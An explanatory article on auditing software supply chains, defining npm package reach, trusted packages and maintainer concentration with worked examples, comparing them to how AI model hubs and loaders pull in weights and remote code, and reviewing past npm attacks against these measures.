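# Auditing AI Model Supply Chains with npm's Measures of Dependency Reach and Maintainer Concentration

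## Packages, models and the question an audit asks

A program's software supply chain consists of the outside code it relies on, the tools that build it, and the accounts whose holders can change either. An AI system adds a trained model, often one that a stranger published and someone else has since altered. Auditing a supply chain means listing these things and finding out who controls them. Researchers have done this for the whole of npm, the main source of JavaScript libraries, by counting how many packages depend on a single package or a single person's account. The same counts could show an operator where an AI system is exposed, but only if depending on a model works like depending on a package, and the two differ in several respects.

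### How npm decides what to install

npm consists of a website, a command-line program and a registry, which is a public database of JavaScript packages. It began as an open-source project in 2009, and GitHub bought the company behind it in 2020, according to npm. The registry held more than 800,000 packages in February 2019, when Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, published the study that supplies most of the measures in this field.

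A package is a folder of code with a file called `package.json` at the top. That file gives the package's name, its version and its dependencies, meaning the other packages its code needs. Each dependency is a name paired with a version range. Version numbers have three parts (major, minor, patch), and by convention only a new major version may break the code that uses the package. The range syntax in npm's *package.json* documentation relies on that convention:

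- `1.2.3` accepts exactly that version.
- `~1.2.3` accepts later patches, but not 1.3.0.
- `^1.2.3` accepts anything later that is still below 2.0.0.
- `*` accepts any version.

When a developer adds a package without specifying a version range, npm writes one in caret form, so a dependency declared the usual way allows releases that don't exist yet.

To install a project, npm picks a version for each entry, reads that package's own `package.json`, and repeats the process until nothing is missing. A dependency that arrives through another package is called transitive. Zimmermann and colleagues found 47 transitive dependencies in Express.js, a JavaScript web framework, and ten in the core of Spring, a comparable Java framework. If B needs version 1 of D and C needs version 2, npm installs both, so a list of package names may not show every copy on the disk.

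Because ranges allow future releases, the same command can install different code on different days. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact tree of packages. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, it also records each package's version, download address and a cryptographic hash of its archive. Fixing a dependency to one exact version or hash is called pinning. On later installs, npm uses the locked versions as long as they still fit the ranges in `package.json`. If a developer has edited a range so that they no longer fit, npm chooses new versions and rewrites the lock file, whereas the stricter command `npm ci` stops with an error.

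A lock file protects only the project that holds it. npm leaves `package-lock.json` out of every package it publishes, and since version 12 it also ignores an older file that let a library ship its own locked tree. Someone who installs a library therefore gets dependency versions that fall within the library's ranges, not necessarily the ones its author tested. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that pinning also keeps out security fixes until somebody regenerates the file.

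JFrog's *npm v12's Biggest Security Change* describes an attack that exploited a version range. Packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, began listing a small package called easy-day-js as a dependency, with the range `^1.11.21`. The next day the attacker published version 1.11.22, which stole credentials from developers' machines. This version fell within the range, so new installs fetched it automatically. Users can set npm to refuse releases younger than a chosen number of days, but it doesn't do so by default.

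### Why every dependency is trusted code

The malicious easy-day-js release ran its code through an install script, a command that a package includes for npm to run during installation. Legitimate packages mostly use install scripts to compile parts written in C or C++, and very few packages need them, according to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026). npm nevertheless ran the scripts of every dependency, including transitive ones. The attacker who compromised axios, a popular library for making web requests, relied on this. They published a clean version of plain-crypto-js, then a version containing a remote-access trojan eighteen hours later. They made the compromised axios release depend on this package, so installing axios was enough to infect a machine.

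That default ended in July 2026 with npm version 12. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), a dependency's install scripts now run only if the project has approved them, and npm no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. Older accounts of npm, including the 2019 study, say that install scripts run automatically, which is still true on any machine that runs an older version with its default settings.

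This gives limited protection, because malicious code in a package can still run when a program uses the package. GitHub explains that attackers used install scripts to avoid waiting for that to happen. JavaScript has no privilege separation between packages, as Zimmermann and colleagues stress, so a package that only pads strings with spaces can read files and open network connections as freely as the application that imports it. Node.js, the usual environment for running JavaScript outside a browser, can now restrict what a whole process may access, but not an individual package within it. Researchers can therefore treat "depends on" as "trusts", at any depth, when they compute a package's reach through the registry.

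### Who may publish

The account that first publishes a package becomes its maintainer and can add others. npm has only one level of access, so each added maintainer can publish new versions, edit the package's metadata and add more maintainers. npm also doesn't tie releases to public source code. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a package needs no linked repository, and that the people who write its code on GitHub need not have publishing rights on npm. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's npm account can therefore release a version containing code that isn't in the project's repository.

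In 2019, npm's list of maintainers was a good guide to who could publish a package. It is less complete now because a maintainer can authorize an automated build workflow to publish. npm's *Trusted publishers* documentation allows up to ten such configurations per package. Someone who can edit one of those workflows in the source repository may therefore be able to publish a release without being on the list.

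Other recent rules also reduce this risk. Under the optional procedure in npm's *Staged publishing* documentation, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Scripts use access tokens, which are long passwords, in place of a person's login, and some of these tokens bypass the second factor. Under GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), tokens that do so can no longer add maintainers or change who has access to a package, but they can still publish directly. npm aims to end that in January 2027, a date repeated in GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). The registry has also begun to scan new releases for malware before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).

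### What a model hub holds

A model hub is a site where anyone can publish and download trained models. One of the most popular, the Hugging Face Hub, held over 2.1 million of them when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, surveyed the main hubs. Each model there has its own Git repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. For a language model the folder usually contains:

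- the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and make up nearly all of the download;
- a configuration file, which gives the type of network and its dimensions;
- a tokenizer, the rules for turning text into the integers the network works on, and back;
- a chat template, a short script that arranges the messages of a conversation into the single stretch of text the model expects;
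- sometimes Python files, for a network design that the standard libraries lack.

The loader is the software that reads all this and prepares the model to run. The Python files are called remote code when a loader can download and run them.

Many repositories hold a derivative, which is a model made from an existing base model. Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights by training it further on new data. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the base model's weights stay fixed, that the loader applies on top of the base. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, say 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model fits in less memory. People who quantize a model or change its file format often publish the converted copy under their own account, and the original author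 may never have seen it.

Whether opening a model file can run code depends on its format. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that can include calls to any function, so opening one can run arbitrary code. Safetensors and GGUF files store data instead. A safetensors file holds the weights and a short header, while GGUF, the format used by the llama.cpp loader, can store the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template in one file.

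A safetensors model still depends on code. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish formats that hold everything needed to rebuild a model from formats that hold only part of it, such as the weights. Safetensors is the second kind, so the description of the network has to come from either the loader's own source code or remote code, and an auditor who checks only the weight file will miss it. A data format also doesn't guarantee safety on its own, because loaders have bugs that a hostile file can exploit.

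### From a line of code to a running model

Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, give a short example of how a program takes on a model. The main line is this:

```python
model = AutoModelForMaskedLM.from_pretrained("bert-base-multilingual-cased")
```

The name in quotation marks belongs to a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. This version fills in missing words in about a hundred languages. The loader is `transformers`, a Python library from Hugging Face. On an ordinary installation the line sets off the following:

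1. `transformers` hands the name to a second library, `huggingface_hub`, which handles downloads. The line gives no version, so the library requests the current state of the repository's main branch, reusing any files that it has already stored and that have not changed.
2. The loader reads `config.json`. The model type there is "bert", and `transformers` selects the matching network definition from its own source code.
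3. It looks for the weights. If the repository has a `model.safetensors` file, a library also named `safetensors` reads it. Failing that, the loader can use `pytorch_model.bin`, a pickle file. The program that opens this one is PyTorch, the framework that does the arithmetic, and its `weights_only` setting limits the file to arrays of numbers and simple values.
4. PyTorch puts the numbers into the network and, if the machine has a graphics processor, copies them there through the chip maker's drivers.
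5. A companion line in the same example loads the tokenizer, which brings in `tokenizer_config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and one more library, `tokenizers`.

BERT isn't a chat model, so it has no chat template. A chat model would have one, and the templating library Jinja would run it each time the program prepared a conversation. Step 2 would be different for a model with an unusual design. Its configuration would point to Python files in the repository, and the loader would download and run them if the developer had set the `trust_remote_code` option.

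The two lines of code depend on four files from one repository and at least five Python packages. The packages come from PyPI, Python's counterpart to the npm registry, and have dependencies of their own. An auditor can trace these packages much as they would trace those in an npm project, because the developer normally lists them in a file and can pin their versions.

A model is harder to find than a package because its name is written in the source code, and no installer collects such names into a lock file. Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 open-source projects that used pre-trained models for their core functions, and only 21.2% documented those models anywhere outside the code. More than half used several models. A developer can pin a model by passing the identifier of an exact commit to `from_pretrained`, but has to add it by hand. Without it, anyone who can write to the model repository's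 main branch can change what the program loads next time. In that respect, an unpinned model name is looser than npm's caret, which doesn't allow updates to the next major version.

The five steps also leave out the model's history. If the line had named a fine-tuned derivative, the loader would never open the base model's repository, and its owner could delete the repository without affecting the running system. But whatever the base model had learned, good or bad, would still be in the weights. If the line had named an adapter, the loader would have to fetch the base model as well, and a change to the base would reach the system directly. A graph of model dependencies therefore has at least two kinds of edge, whereas npm's graph has one.

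An auditor asks the same two questions about a JavaScript program and an AI system: what does it rely on, and who could change it? The auditor can read most of the answer for a JavaScript program from lock files and the registry's lists of maintainers, but has to assemble the answer for an AI system from loading code, repository files and the history of the weights.

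## How reach and maintainer concentration are computed in npm

The npm studies begin with a directed graph in which each point is a package and an arrow runs from each package to every package it needs. Zimmermann and colleagues drew an arrow for every regular dependency, the kind npm installs along with a package, and ignored version numbers. They made a separate graph for each date because packages and dependencies are added and removed over time. The last graph, from April 2018, had 676,539 packages and 4,543,473 arrows.

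A graph of six packages can show how the measures work. Packages `a` and `b` depend on `web`, and `b` also depends on `log`. Both `web` and `log` depend on `pad`, and `log` also depends on `col`. Ana publishes `pad`, Ben publishes `web` and `log`, Cy publishes `col` and `log`, and Dee publishes `a` and `b`.

### Package reach and implicitly trusted packages

The package reach of a package $p$, written $PR(p)$, is the set of all other packages that depend on $p$, directly or transitively. Following the arrows backwards from $p$ finds every package in the set. The arrows lead back from `pad` to `web` and `log`, and from there to `a` and `b`, so `pad` has a reach of 4.

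The implicitly trusted packages of $p$, written $ITP(p)$, are those that $p$ depends on, directly or transitively. They are the packages reached by following the arrows forwards from $p$. Anyone who installs `b` also gets `web`, `log`, `pad` and `col`.

| Package | Maintainers | Package reach | Implicitly trusted packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pad` | Ana | 4: `web`, `log`, `a`, `b` | 0 |
| `col` | Cy | 2: `log`, `b` | 0 |
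| `web` | Ben | 2: `a`, `b` | 1: `pad` |
| `log` | Ben, Cy | 1: `b` | 2: `pad`, `col` |
| `a` | Dee | 0 | 2: `web`, `pad` |
| `b` | Dee | 0 | 4: `web`, `log`, `pad`, `col` |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two averages are equal in any graph. Let $o(p,q)$ be 1 if $q$ depends on $p$, directly or transitively, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_p |PR(p)| = \sum_p \sum_q o(p,q) = \sum_q \sum_p o(p,q) = \sum_q |ITP(q)|.$$

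Both totals count the nine pairs of packages here in which one depends on the other. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) swaps the order of the sums in the same way to calculate how much PyPI as a whole would gain if one package were better maintained.

An auditor can check their own code by comparing the average number of packages that a package trusts with the average number it reaches. If the two differ for the same graph, something has gone wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues report that in 2018 the average npm package trusted about 80 others and reached about 230. Under their definitions, those can't both be averages over the same graph.

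For a single package, reach and trust measure different security risks. Reach is the number of other packages an attacker could affect by compromising this one, and trust is the number of other packages that could harm someone who installs it. In the example, `pad` reaches four packages and trusts none, while `b` trusts four and reaches none. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the difference with two graphs of six packages each, both with an average reach and average trust of 5/6. In the first, five packages depend only on the sixth, so the sixth reaches five others but no package trusts more than one. In the second, no package reaches more than three others, but one package trusts three.

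Averages hide this difference, so a study of concentration needs another measure. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, borrow the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income or wealth. If $x_i$ is the reach of package $i$, $n$ the number of packages and $\bar{x}$ the average reach, then

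$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The index is 0 if all packages have the same reach and $1 - 1/n$ if one of $n$ packages has all of it. In the graph where five packages depend on one, the index is 0.83 for reach, the maximum for six packages, and 0.17 for trust. In the graph of `pad` and its dependents, it is 0.5 for both.

Total reach counts a package once for every dependency it has, so a share of total reach differs from the share of packages reached. Tsakpinis and colleagues find that 730 packages, or 0.1% of PyPI, account for about 80% of the total impact in their model, but this doesn't mean that those packages reach 80% of PyPI. In the example, `pad` accounts for four of the nine pairs (44%) but reaches four of the six packages (67%). Adding reaches together also counts some packages twice. `pad` and `web` have reaches of 4 and 2, but together they reach only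 four packages.

### From packages to accounts

An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish new versions of all that maintainer's packages. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore define maintainer reach as the union of the reaches of those packages:

$$MR(m) = \bigcup_{p \,:\, m \in M(p)} PR(p),$$

where $M(p)$ is the set of accounts that can publish $p$. Ana reaches four packages through `pad`. Ben's `web` reaches `a` and `b`, and his `log` reaches `b` again, so he reaches two. Cy also reaches two, `log` and `b`. Dee reaches none, since nothing depends on `a` or `b`.

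The implicitly trusted maintainers of a package, $ITM(p)$, are all the accounts that can publish at least one of its implicitly trusted packages. These are Ana and Ben for `a`, Ana, Ben and Cy for `b`, Ana and Cy for `log`, and only Ana for `web`. `pad` and `col` have none. The sizes of these sets add up to 8, as do the four maintainer reaches. The averages differ this time because maintainer reach is averaged over four accounts and the size of $ITM(p)$ over six packages.

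Both definitions leave out the package itself, which matters in an audit. A maintainer's own package counts towards maintainer reach only if it depends on another of that maintainer's packages, as Cy's `log` depends on `col`. Dee has a reach of 0, but anyone who steals her account can publish a malicious `b`. She also isn't counted among the trusted maintainers of `b`, although anyone who installs `b` has to trust her.

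Tsakpinis and colleagues count each package as part of its own reach. This adds exactly one to the reach of every package, so the average in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The effect on maintainers is less even:

| Account | Reach as defined | With own packages | Direct dependents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Dee | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When each maintainer's own packages are counted, Ben and Cy no longer tie, and Dee no longer appears harmless. An auditor who wants to know which accounts could change a system should include those packages.

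The last column follows *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021; a different Zimmermann), which also uses the term "maintainer reach" but counts only the packages that depend directly on something the maintainer publishes. By that count Ana looks no more important than Ben or Cy, because two of the four packages she reaches, `a` and `b`, depend on `pad` only through `web` and `log`. Figures for maintainer reach from different studies may therefore not be comparable. *On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (Kula, Ouni and colleagues, 2017) calls the direct count for a package its "dependents".

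### Finding the few accounts that reach the most

Someone who steals several accounts wants the group with the largest combined reach. Taking the accounts with the largest individual reaches can be a poor choice because those reaches may overlap. Zimmermann and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which builds the group one account at a time, always adding the account that reaches the most packages not already covered.

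When maintainers' own packages count toward their reach, the search picks Ana first because she reaches every package except `col`. Ben has the next largest reach, but Ana already covers the four packages he reaches, so adding him leaves the total at five. Adding Cy brings in `col`, so Ana and Cy together reach all six packages.

Greedy search doesn't always find the group of accounts that reaches the most packages. Suppose one account reaches packages 1, 2, 3 and 4, a second reaches 1, 2 and 5, and a third reaches 3, 4 and 6. If the search has to pick two accounts, it picks the first because it reaches the most packages, and adding either of the others brings the total to only five. The second and third accounts together reach all six.

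The greedy search finds a group of $k$ accounts that reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as many packages as the best possible group of $k$ accounts. Suppose the best group reaches $B$ packages. At any step, adding all $k$ of its accounts to the greedy group would make up the greedy group's shortfall from $B$, so at least one of them would make up at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy search adds an account that does at least as well, so each step leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the previous shortfall. After $k$ steps, the shortfall is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k B$, which is less than $B/e$.

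Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024), in *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, credit this guarantee to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher in 1978. According to *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019), Feige later showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The best group reaches at least as much as the greedy one, so an auditor knows that the greedy result never overstates the maximum reach. Zimmermann and colleagues find that 20 accounts reach more than half of npm, but a different 20 could reach even more.

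Finding the exact best group is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is set cover, which asks whether some $k$ sets from a given list contain every item between them. Any set-cover puzzle can take the form of an npm registry:

1. Create an account for each set, and have it publish one package.
2. Create a package for each item, and have one extra account publish all of these.
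3. Make each item's package depend on the packages of the sets that contain the item.

Each set's account then reaches exactly the items in its set, and the extra account reaches nothing. The best $k$ accounts reach every item if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could quickly find those accounts could quickly solve set cover.

Trying every group isn't feasible at npm's scale. The 2018 data include 199,327 maintainers, who form about $4 \times 10^{87}$ groups of 20. It may be easy for a single system. If 60 accounts can change it, there are 34,220 groups of three, and a short script can check them all.

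### Development dependencies

Some dependencies, such as test runners, are tools for the people who write a package. npm installs these development dependencies for someone working on `web` itself, but not for someone who installs `web` as part of another project. Zimmermann and colleagues normally leave them out, and so do Decan and colleagues and *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025). Decan and colleagues add that many packages don't list their development dependencies completely.

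The 2018 attack on eslint-scope showed that leaving out development dependencies can understate a package's reach. The package is part of a tool that checks JavaScript code, so most projects that use it do so during development. To estimate how far the attack could spread, Zimmermann and colleagues added each package's direct development dependencies to the graph. If the developers of `web` used `log` for testing, `log` would reach `web` as well as `b`, and its reach would rise from 1 to 2. It still wouldn't reach `a`, because installing `a` doesn't install the testing tools of `web`. But an attacker with access to a `web` developer's machine might find a token for publishing `web`, and could then use it to attack `a`.

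Including development dependencies greatly increases the dependency count. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) sampled 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm. The median project had 150 transitive dependencies in production and 848 with development dependencies included.

The label in `package.json` doesn't reliably separate production dependencies from development dependencies. In the projects that *Not All Dependencies are Equal* (2022) examined, 28.2% of the dependencies that ended up in production were listed as development dependencies. *A Longitudinal Study of Dependency Reclassifications in JavaScript Projects* (2026) found that developers also make the opposite mistake, installing tools as production dependencies and often correcting this only after long use. An auditor should count the dependencies in the finished build, and separately count those on the machines that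 produce it.

### Package names or exact versions

npm grants publishing rights for a whole package, so a graph of package names suits questions about accounts. It can be wrong about what a package installs. Suppose `log` began to need `col` in version 2.0, and `b` accepts only version 1.0 of `log`. The graph still has a path from `b` through `log` to `col`, although installing `b` never installs `col`.

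A versioned graph avoids this by having a point for every version, at the cost of being much larger. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, made both kinds of graph for packages related to language models:

| Registry | Points, names only | Points, every version | Arrows, names only | Arrows, every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 10,354 | 123,992 | 26,492 | 685,660 |
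| npm | 3,132 | 89,077 | 2,212 | 134,421 |

In a versioned graph, one dependent package with 50 releases can look like 50 dependents, so anyone measuring reach has to merge the versions before counting. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, keep names and versions in the same graph. They link each version to the names of the packages it needs and to the newest version of each package that its version range accepts.

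The right graph depends on the threat. For a known flaw in an existing version, the auditor needs to know which packages install that version. A future malicious release isn't in any graph yet, so the auditor needs to know which packages have version ranges that would accept it.

He and colleagues handle future releases by checking the last arrow on each path, which points to the compromised package. The attack passes along that arrow only if its version range is floating, meaning that it accepts new releases. If `web` pins `pad` to an exact version, a malicious update to `pad` can still reach `log`, and `b` through `log`, but not `web` or `a`. If `b` pins `web` and `log` instead, it is still exposed to an attack on `pad`, because `web` and `log` decide which versions of `pad` they accept. A lock file in a project that installs `b` would stop the update, since it also fixes the versions of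 transitive dependencies.

### Latest releases or installed trees

Most studies of the whole registry use the dependencies of each package's latest release, as He and colleagues did for 1,566,434 packages. This is practical, but it misses the dependencies of older releases that people still use. Decan and colleagues removed about 250 npm packages that existed only to depend on as many others as possible. Each such package adds one to the reach of every package it depends on without putting any real user at risk.

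Even with the right releases, following version ranges doesn't always give the dependency tree that npm installs. Liu and colleagues describe a package C that accepts any version of D from 1.1.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The newest match is 1.2.0, which depends on package E. But if the tree already contains D 1.1.0, npm reuses it and never installs E. An analysis that always chooses the newest match wrongly includes both D 1.2.0 and E.

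To see how often this matters, they installed 82,415 package versions and compared the resulting trees with the predictions of two tools. A simple tool that follows version ranges got 53.33% of the trees exactly right. Their own program, which imitates npm's rules, got 90.58%, excluding cases it couldn't calculate. The difference was much smaller for vulnerable packages, where the simple tool found 97.7% of those in the real installations and theirs found 98.1%. The simple tool found 78.31% of the paths by which those packages arrived, and theirs found 92.60%. These last percentages measure only what each tool missed, so they don't count packages the simple tool wrongly added, such as E.

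He and colleagues say that exact reach is generally impossible to compute for all of npm, because the version of a dependency that a package receives varies with what else is in the same tree. An auditor of one system can get the exact set of trusted packages from the lock file or the installed folder, then look up who publishes each one. The auditor needs the approximate graph only to compare packages across the registry, for example to judge how attractive `pad` is to an attacker.

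### Weighting by downloads

Package reach gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a popular framework. He and colleagues weight packages by downloads instead:

$$\text{impact}(p) = \frac{\text{downloads of the packages that } p \text{ reaches}}{\text{downloads of all packages}}.$$

The worked example adds up seven download figures for a package with six dependents, so the sum appears to include the package's own downloads. The result is 0.92, meaning an attack on that package would affect 92% of all downloads.

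A share of downloads isn't a share of users, though. Suppose people install `a` 10 times and `b` 90 times, always on a clean machine, and install nothing else directly. Each installation of `a` downloads three packages and each installation of `b` downloads five, for a total of 480. With own downloads included, the results are:

| Package | Package reach | Share of downloads affected | Share of installations affected |
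|---|---|---|---|
| `pad` | 4 | 81% | 100% |
| `col` | 2 | 56% | 90% |
| `web` | 2 | 42% | 100% |
| `log` | 1 | 38% | 90% |

`col` looks more dangerous than `web` when judged by downloads, even though `web` is in every installation and `col` is not. This happens because each installation of `b` counts three times for `col` (as `col`, `log` and `b`) but only twice for `web`. An auditor who knows how often an organization deploys each application can avoid this problem by counting deployments instead.

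Download figures are also noisy. Tsakpinis and colleagues note that PyPI dropped them from its official service, partly because automated downloads and caching distort them. In their data, downloads had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with PageRank, which gives a package a higher score when other high-scoring packages depend on it. Zahan and colleagues combined the 10,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents and the 10,000 with the most downloads. The combined list had 14,892 packages, so the two lists shared only about half their entries.

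### One maintainer or many

Suppose Ana gives a colleague, Eve, the right to publish `pad`. Eve now has a reach of 4, and `web`, `log`, `a` and `b` each trust one more account. Every maintainer measure that changes indicates more risk. The result of the greedy search stays the same, because Eve reaches nothing that Ana doesn't. But the packages that depend on `pad` are safer in one respect, because Eve can publish a fix if Ana disappears.

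Software engineers measure that other risk with the truck factor. *Myth* (2024) gives its original definition as the number of developers who would have to stop contributing for a project to be at risk of dying. If only Ana can publish `pad`, losing her would stop new releases. Abandonment can also lead to an attack. The maintainer of event-stream, a popular package, no longer needed it and handed it to a volunteer who turned out to be malicious.

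Adding maintainers makes a package less likely to be abandoned but more likely to have an account stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that each maintainer has a 20% chance of quitting in a given year, each account has a 1% chance of being stolen, and all of these events are independent. With one maintainer, the package has a 20% chance of being abandoned and a 1% chance of a stolen account. With three, the chances are 0.8% and 3%. With 20, abandonment is almost impossible, but the chance of at least one theft is 18%. The second and third maintainers help a great deal, and later ones mostly add risk. In reality, extra maintainers protect less against abandonment than this, since those who work for the same company may all leave together.

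Zahan and colleagues list both "too many maintainers" and "overloaded maintainer" as warning signs. The average npm package had 1.7 maintainers, while the 1% of packages with the most maintainers averaged 32.4. Adding 421 popular packages with many maintainers to the rest of the popular group barely changed the group's average package size, so large teams didn't simply reflect large packages.

Of the 470 maintainers who answered the survey, fewer than 20% accepted either sign as a weak link, and more than 40% disagreed. One wrote that having many maintainers is fine "as long as they are known people". The survey went only to the 10% of maintainers with the most packages, so respondents who rejected "overloaded maintainer" may have been defending their own position. The objection about known people is stronger, because a count of accounts leaves out who holds them and how well the holders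 protect them.

Studies also differ in whom they count as a maintainer. Tsakpinis and colleagues report that 42.6% of their 730 highest-impact packages have a single maintainer, but they base this on who owns each package's GitHub repository. They count one maintainer for a personal repository and all associated members for an organization's repository, though some of those members may have no right to publish the package. An auditor needs the number of accounts that can publish the package to assess the risk of theft, and the number of people who still work on it to assess the risk of abandonment. An unused account adds to the risk of theft without reducing the risk of abandonment, so its publishing rights should be revoked.

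## What the npm counts found and how well they foretold attacks

Zimmermann and colleagues stopped collecting data in April 2018, when npm had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. The registry has grown several times over since then, so their results are out of date, but later attacks can be used to test whether reach and maintainer concentration point to dangerous packages. Many of the packages that attackers went on to hijack had scored highly on these measures, but the worms of 2025 and 2026 also spread to hundreds of packages that few people download.

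### npm in April 2018

Installing the average package meant trusting about 80 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average package declared only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but those had dependencies of their own, so the total, including indirect dependencies, grew much faster. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers on average, and many of them were small utilities or libraries with no dependencies. Even so, 643 of these 10,000 relied on at least 100 maintainers each.

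Reach was far more uneven than trust. About 80% of packages had no dependents, so their reach was zero. About 24,500 packages, or 3.6% of npm, reached ten or more others. The top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086, or a fifth to a quarter of the registry.

The average package had 1.35 maintainers over its lifetime, or 2.83 among the 5,000 most popular, and the average maintainer controlled almost 4.5 packages. Some 391 maintainers, 0.2% of the total, each reached more than 10,000 packages. Adding more accounts to the 20 that together reached over half of npm raised the total only slightly. All these numbers had risen quickly:

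| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages that reach at least 10 others | about 9,500 | about 24,500 |
| Maintainers who reach more than 10 packages | 2,152 | 10,534 |
| Maintainers who reach more than 10,000 packages | 59 | 391 |

Part of this rise reflects npm's growth. In 2018, 10,000 packages made up a smaller share of the registry than in 2015, so more accounts would have passed that threshold even if each account's share of the registry had stayed the same.

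The growth in trust paused in 2016, around the time of the left-pad incident. In March of that year, the owner of left-pad, a few lines of code that pad strings with spaces, removed it from npm. According to Decan and colleagues, this broke thousands of projects that depended on it directly or indirectly, including the text editor Atom and the JavaScript compiler Babel. The damage was due entirely to the package's reach, with no attack involved.

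Decan and colleagues suggested that the left-pad incident also caused the pause. Left-pad's owner had withdrawn more than a hundred other packages, which could have lowered the averages without any change in developers' habits. Zimmermann and colleagues tested for this by removing all of that owner's packages from their data, and the pause remained. Developers started to use dependencies differently around 2016, but the data can't show that left-pad was the reason.

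### Other registries and later counts

npm was the largest of the seven registries that Decan and colleagues compared, with 462,000 of their 830,000 packages in April 2017. It also had two thirds of the 20.5 million dependencies declared across all releases. That comes to about 4.5 dependencies per release, against 4.2 for Perl's registry, 2.4 for Ruby's and 1.8 for .NET's.

Dependencies were concentrated in all seven registries, not just JavaScript's. Most packages depended on others, and most dependencies were on a small proportion of packages. The authors still warn against assuming that findings from one registry apply to another. In earlier work, they traced some of the differences between registries to how much each language's standard library provides, since developers don't need to install a package for a function they already have.

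By September 2023 npm had 3,946,361 packages, nearly six times as many as in the 2018 data. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, drew a random sample from these and could analyse 1,077,946 of them. Of the packages analysed, 61.3% depended on at least one other package and 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. A few widely used packages still mattered far more than the rest, since 23 of about 1,500 vulnerabilities made up half of the cases in which a package inherited one.

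Zimmermann and colleagues had estimated that 30% to 40% of packages relied on vulnerable code for most of the period they studied. The lower figure doesn't show that npm became safer, because Zimmermann's team ignored versions in their 2018 graph and counted flaws that had no patch yet, whereas Robinson and colleagues looked up the flaws in the particular versions each package would install.

The density of the graph is just as hard to compare over time. The September 2023 graph by He and colleagues has five dependencies per package, but it covers fewer than half of the packages then on npm. Zimmermann and colleagues give totals for 2018 that work out to 6.7 per package, but they also report an average of 2.8 direct dependencies, and the two figures can't both describe the same graph. An auditor shouldn't infer a trend from these numbers, or cite the finding that 20 accounts reached half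 of npm as if it described the registry today.

### Reach and the choice of target

Seven well-known incidents differ in how someone gained control of a package and in how the harm travelled:

| Incident | Size of the first target | How someone gained control | How the harm travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, 2016 | Thousands of dependent projects | The owner removed it | Dependencies |
| eslint-scope, 2018 | Reach over 100,000, counting development dependencies | Stolen account | Dependencies |
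| event-stream, 2018 | Reach 5,466 | The maintainer gave a stranger publishing rights | Dependencies |
| colors.js | Over 20 million downloads a week | The owner sabotaged it | Dependencies |
| debug, chalk and 16 others, 2025 | Over 2 billion downloads a week together | Phished account | Dependencies |
| axios, 2026 | A popular library | Stolen token | Dependencies |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | About 150 million downloads a week | Stolen access to GitHub | Dependencies and stolen credentials |

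Event-stream had a reach of 5,466 in April 2018, and 1,165 other packages had as much or more. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that an attacker could easily repeat the attack on another package and do more harm. But event-stream was also in the top 0.2% of npm's 676,539 packages. Reach was therefore useful for narrowing the list of likely targets to about 1,200, but it gave no reason to pick event-stream from among them.

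Event-stream stood out because a stranger could get publishing rights by asking. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* quotes its maintainer, Dominic Tarr, as saying of the volunteer that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". Tarr added that npm developers had long shared publishing rights this way. A popular 2013 blog post had advised maintainers to give commit access to anyone who sent them a contribution. No measure built from dependencies and maintainer lists would have detected this willingness to hand over a package.

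Eslint-scope ranks higher, with only 347 packages above it, but it is weaker evidence. Its reach exceeds 100,000 only if direct development dependencies count, and Zimmermann and colleagues included those because they already knew that the attack had gone through a development tool. A fair forecast would have had to include them before the attack happened in July 2018.

The selection of cases also makes reach look like a better predictor of attacks than it is. Attacks on obscure packages may never be noticed or written up, so a list of famous attacks will over-represent packages with many users even if attackers ignore reach when choosing targets.

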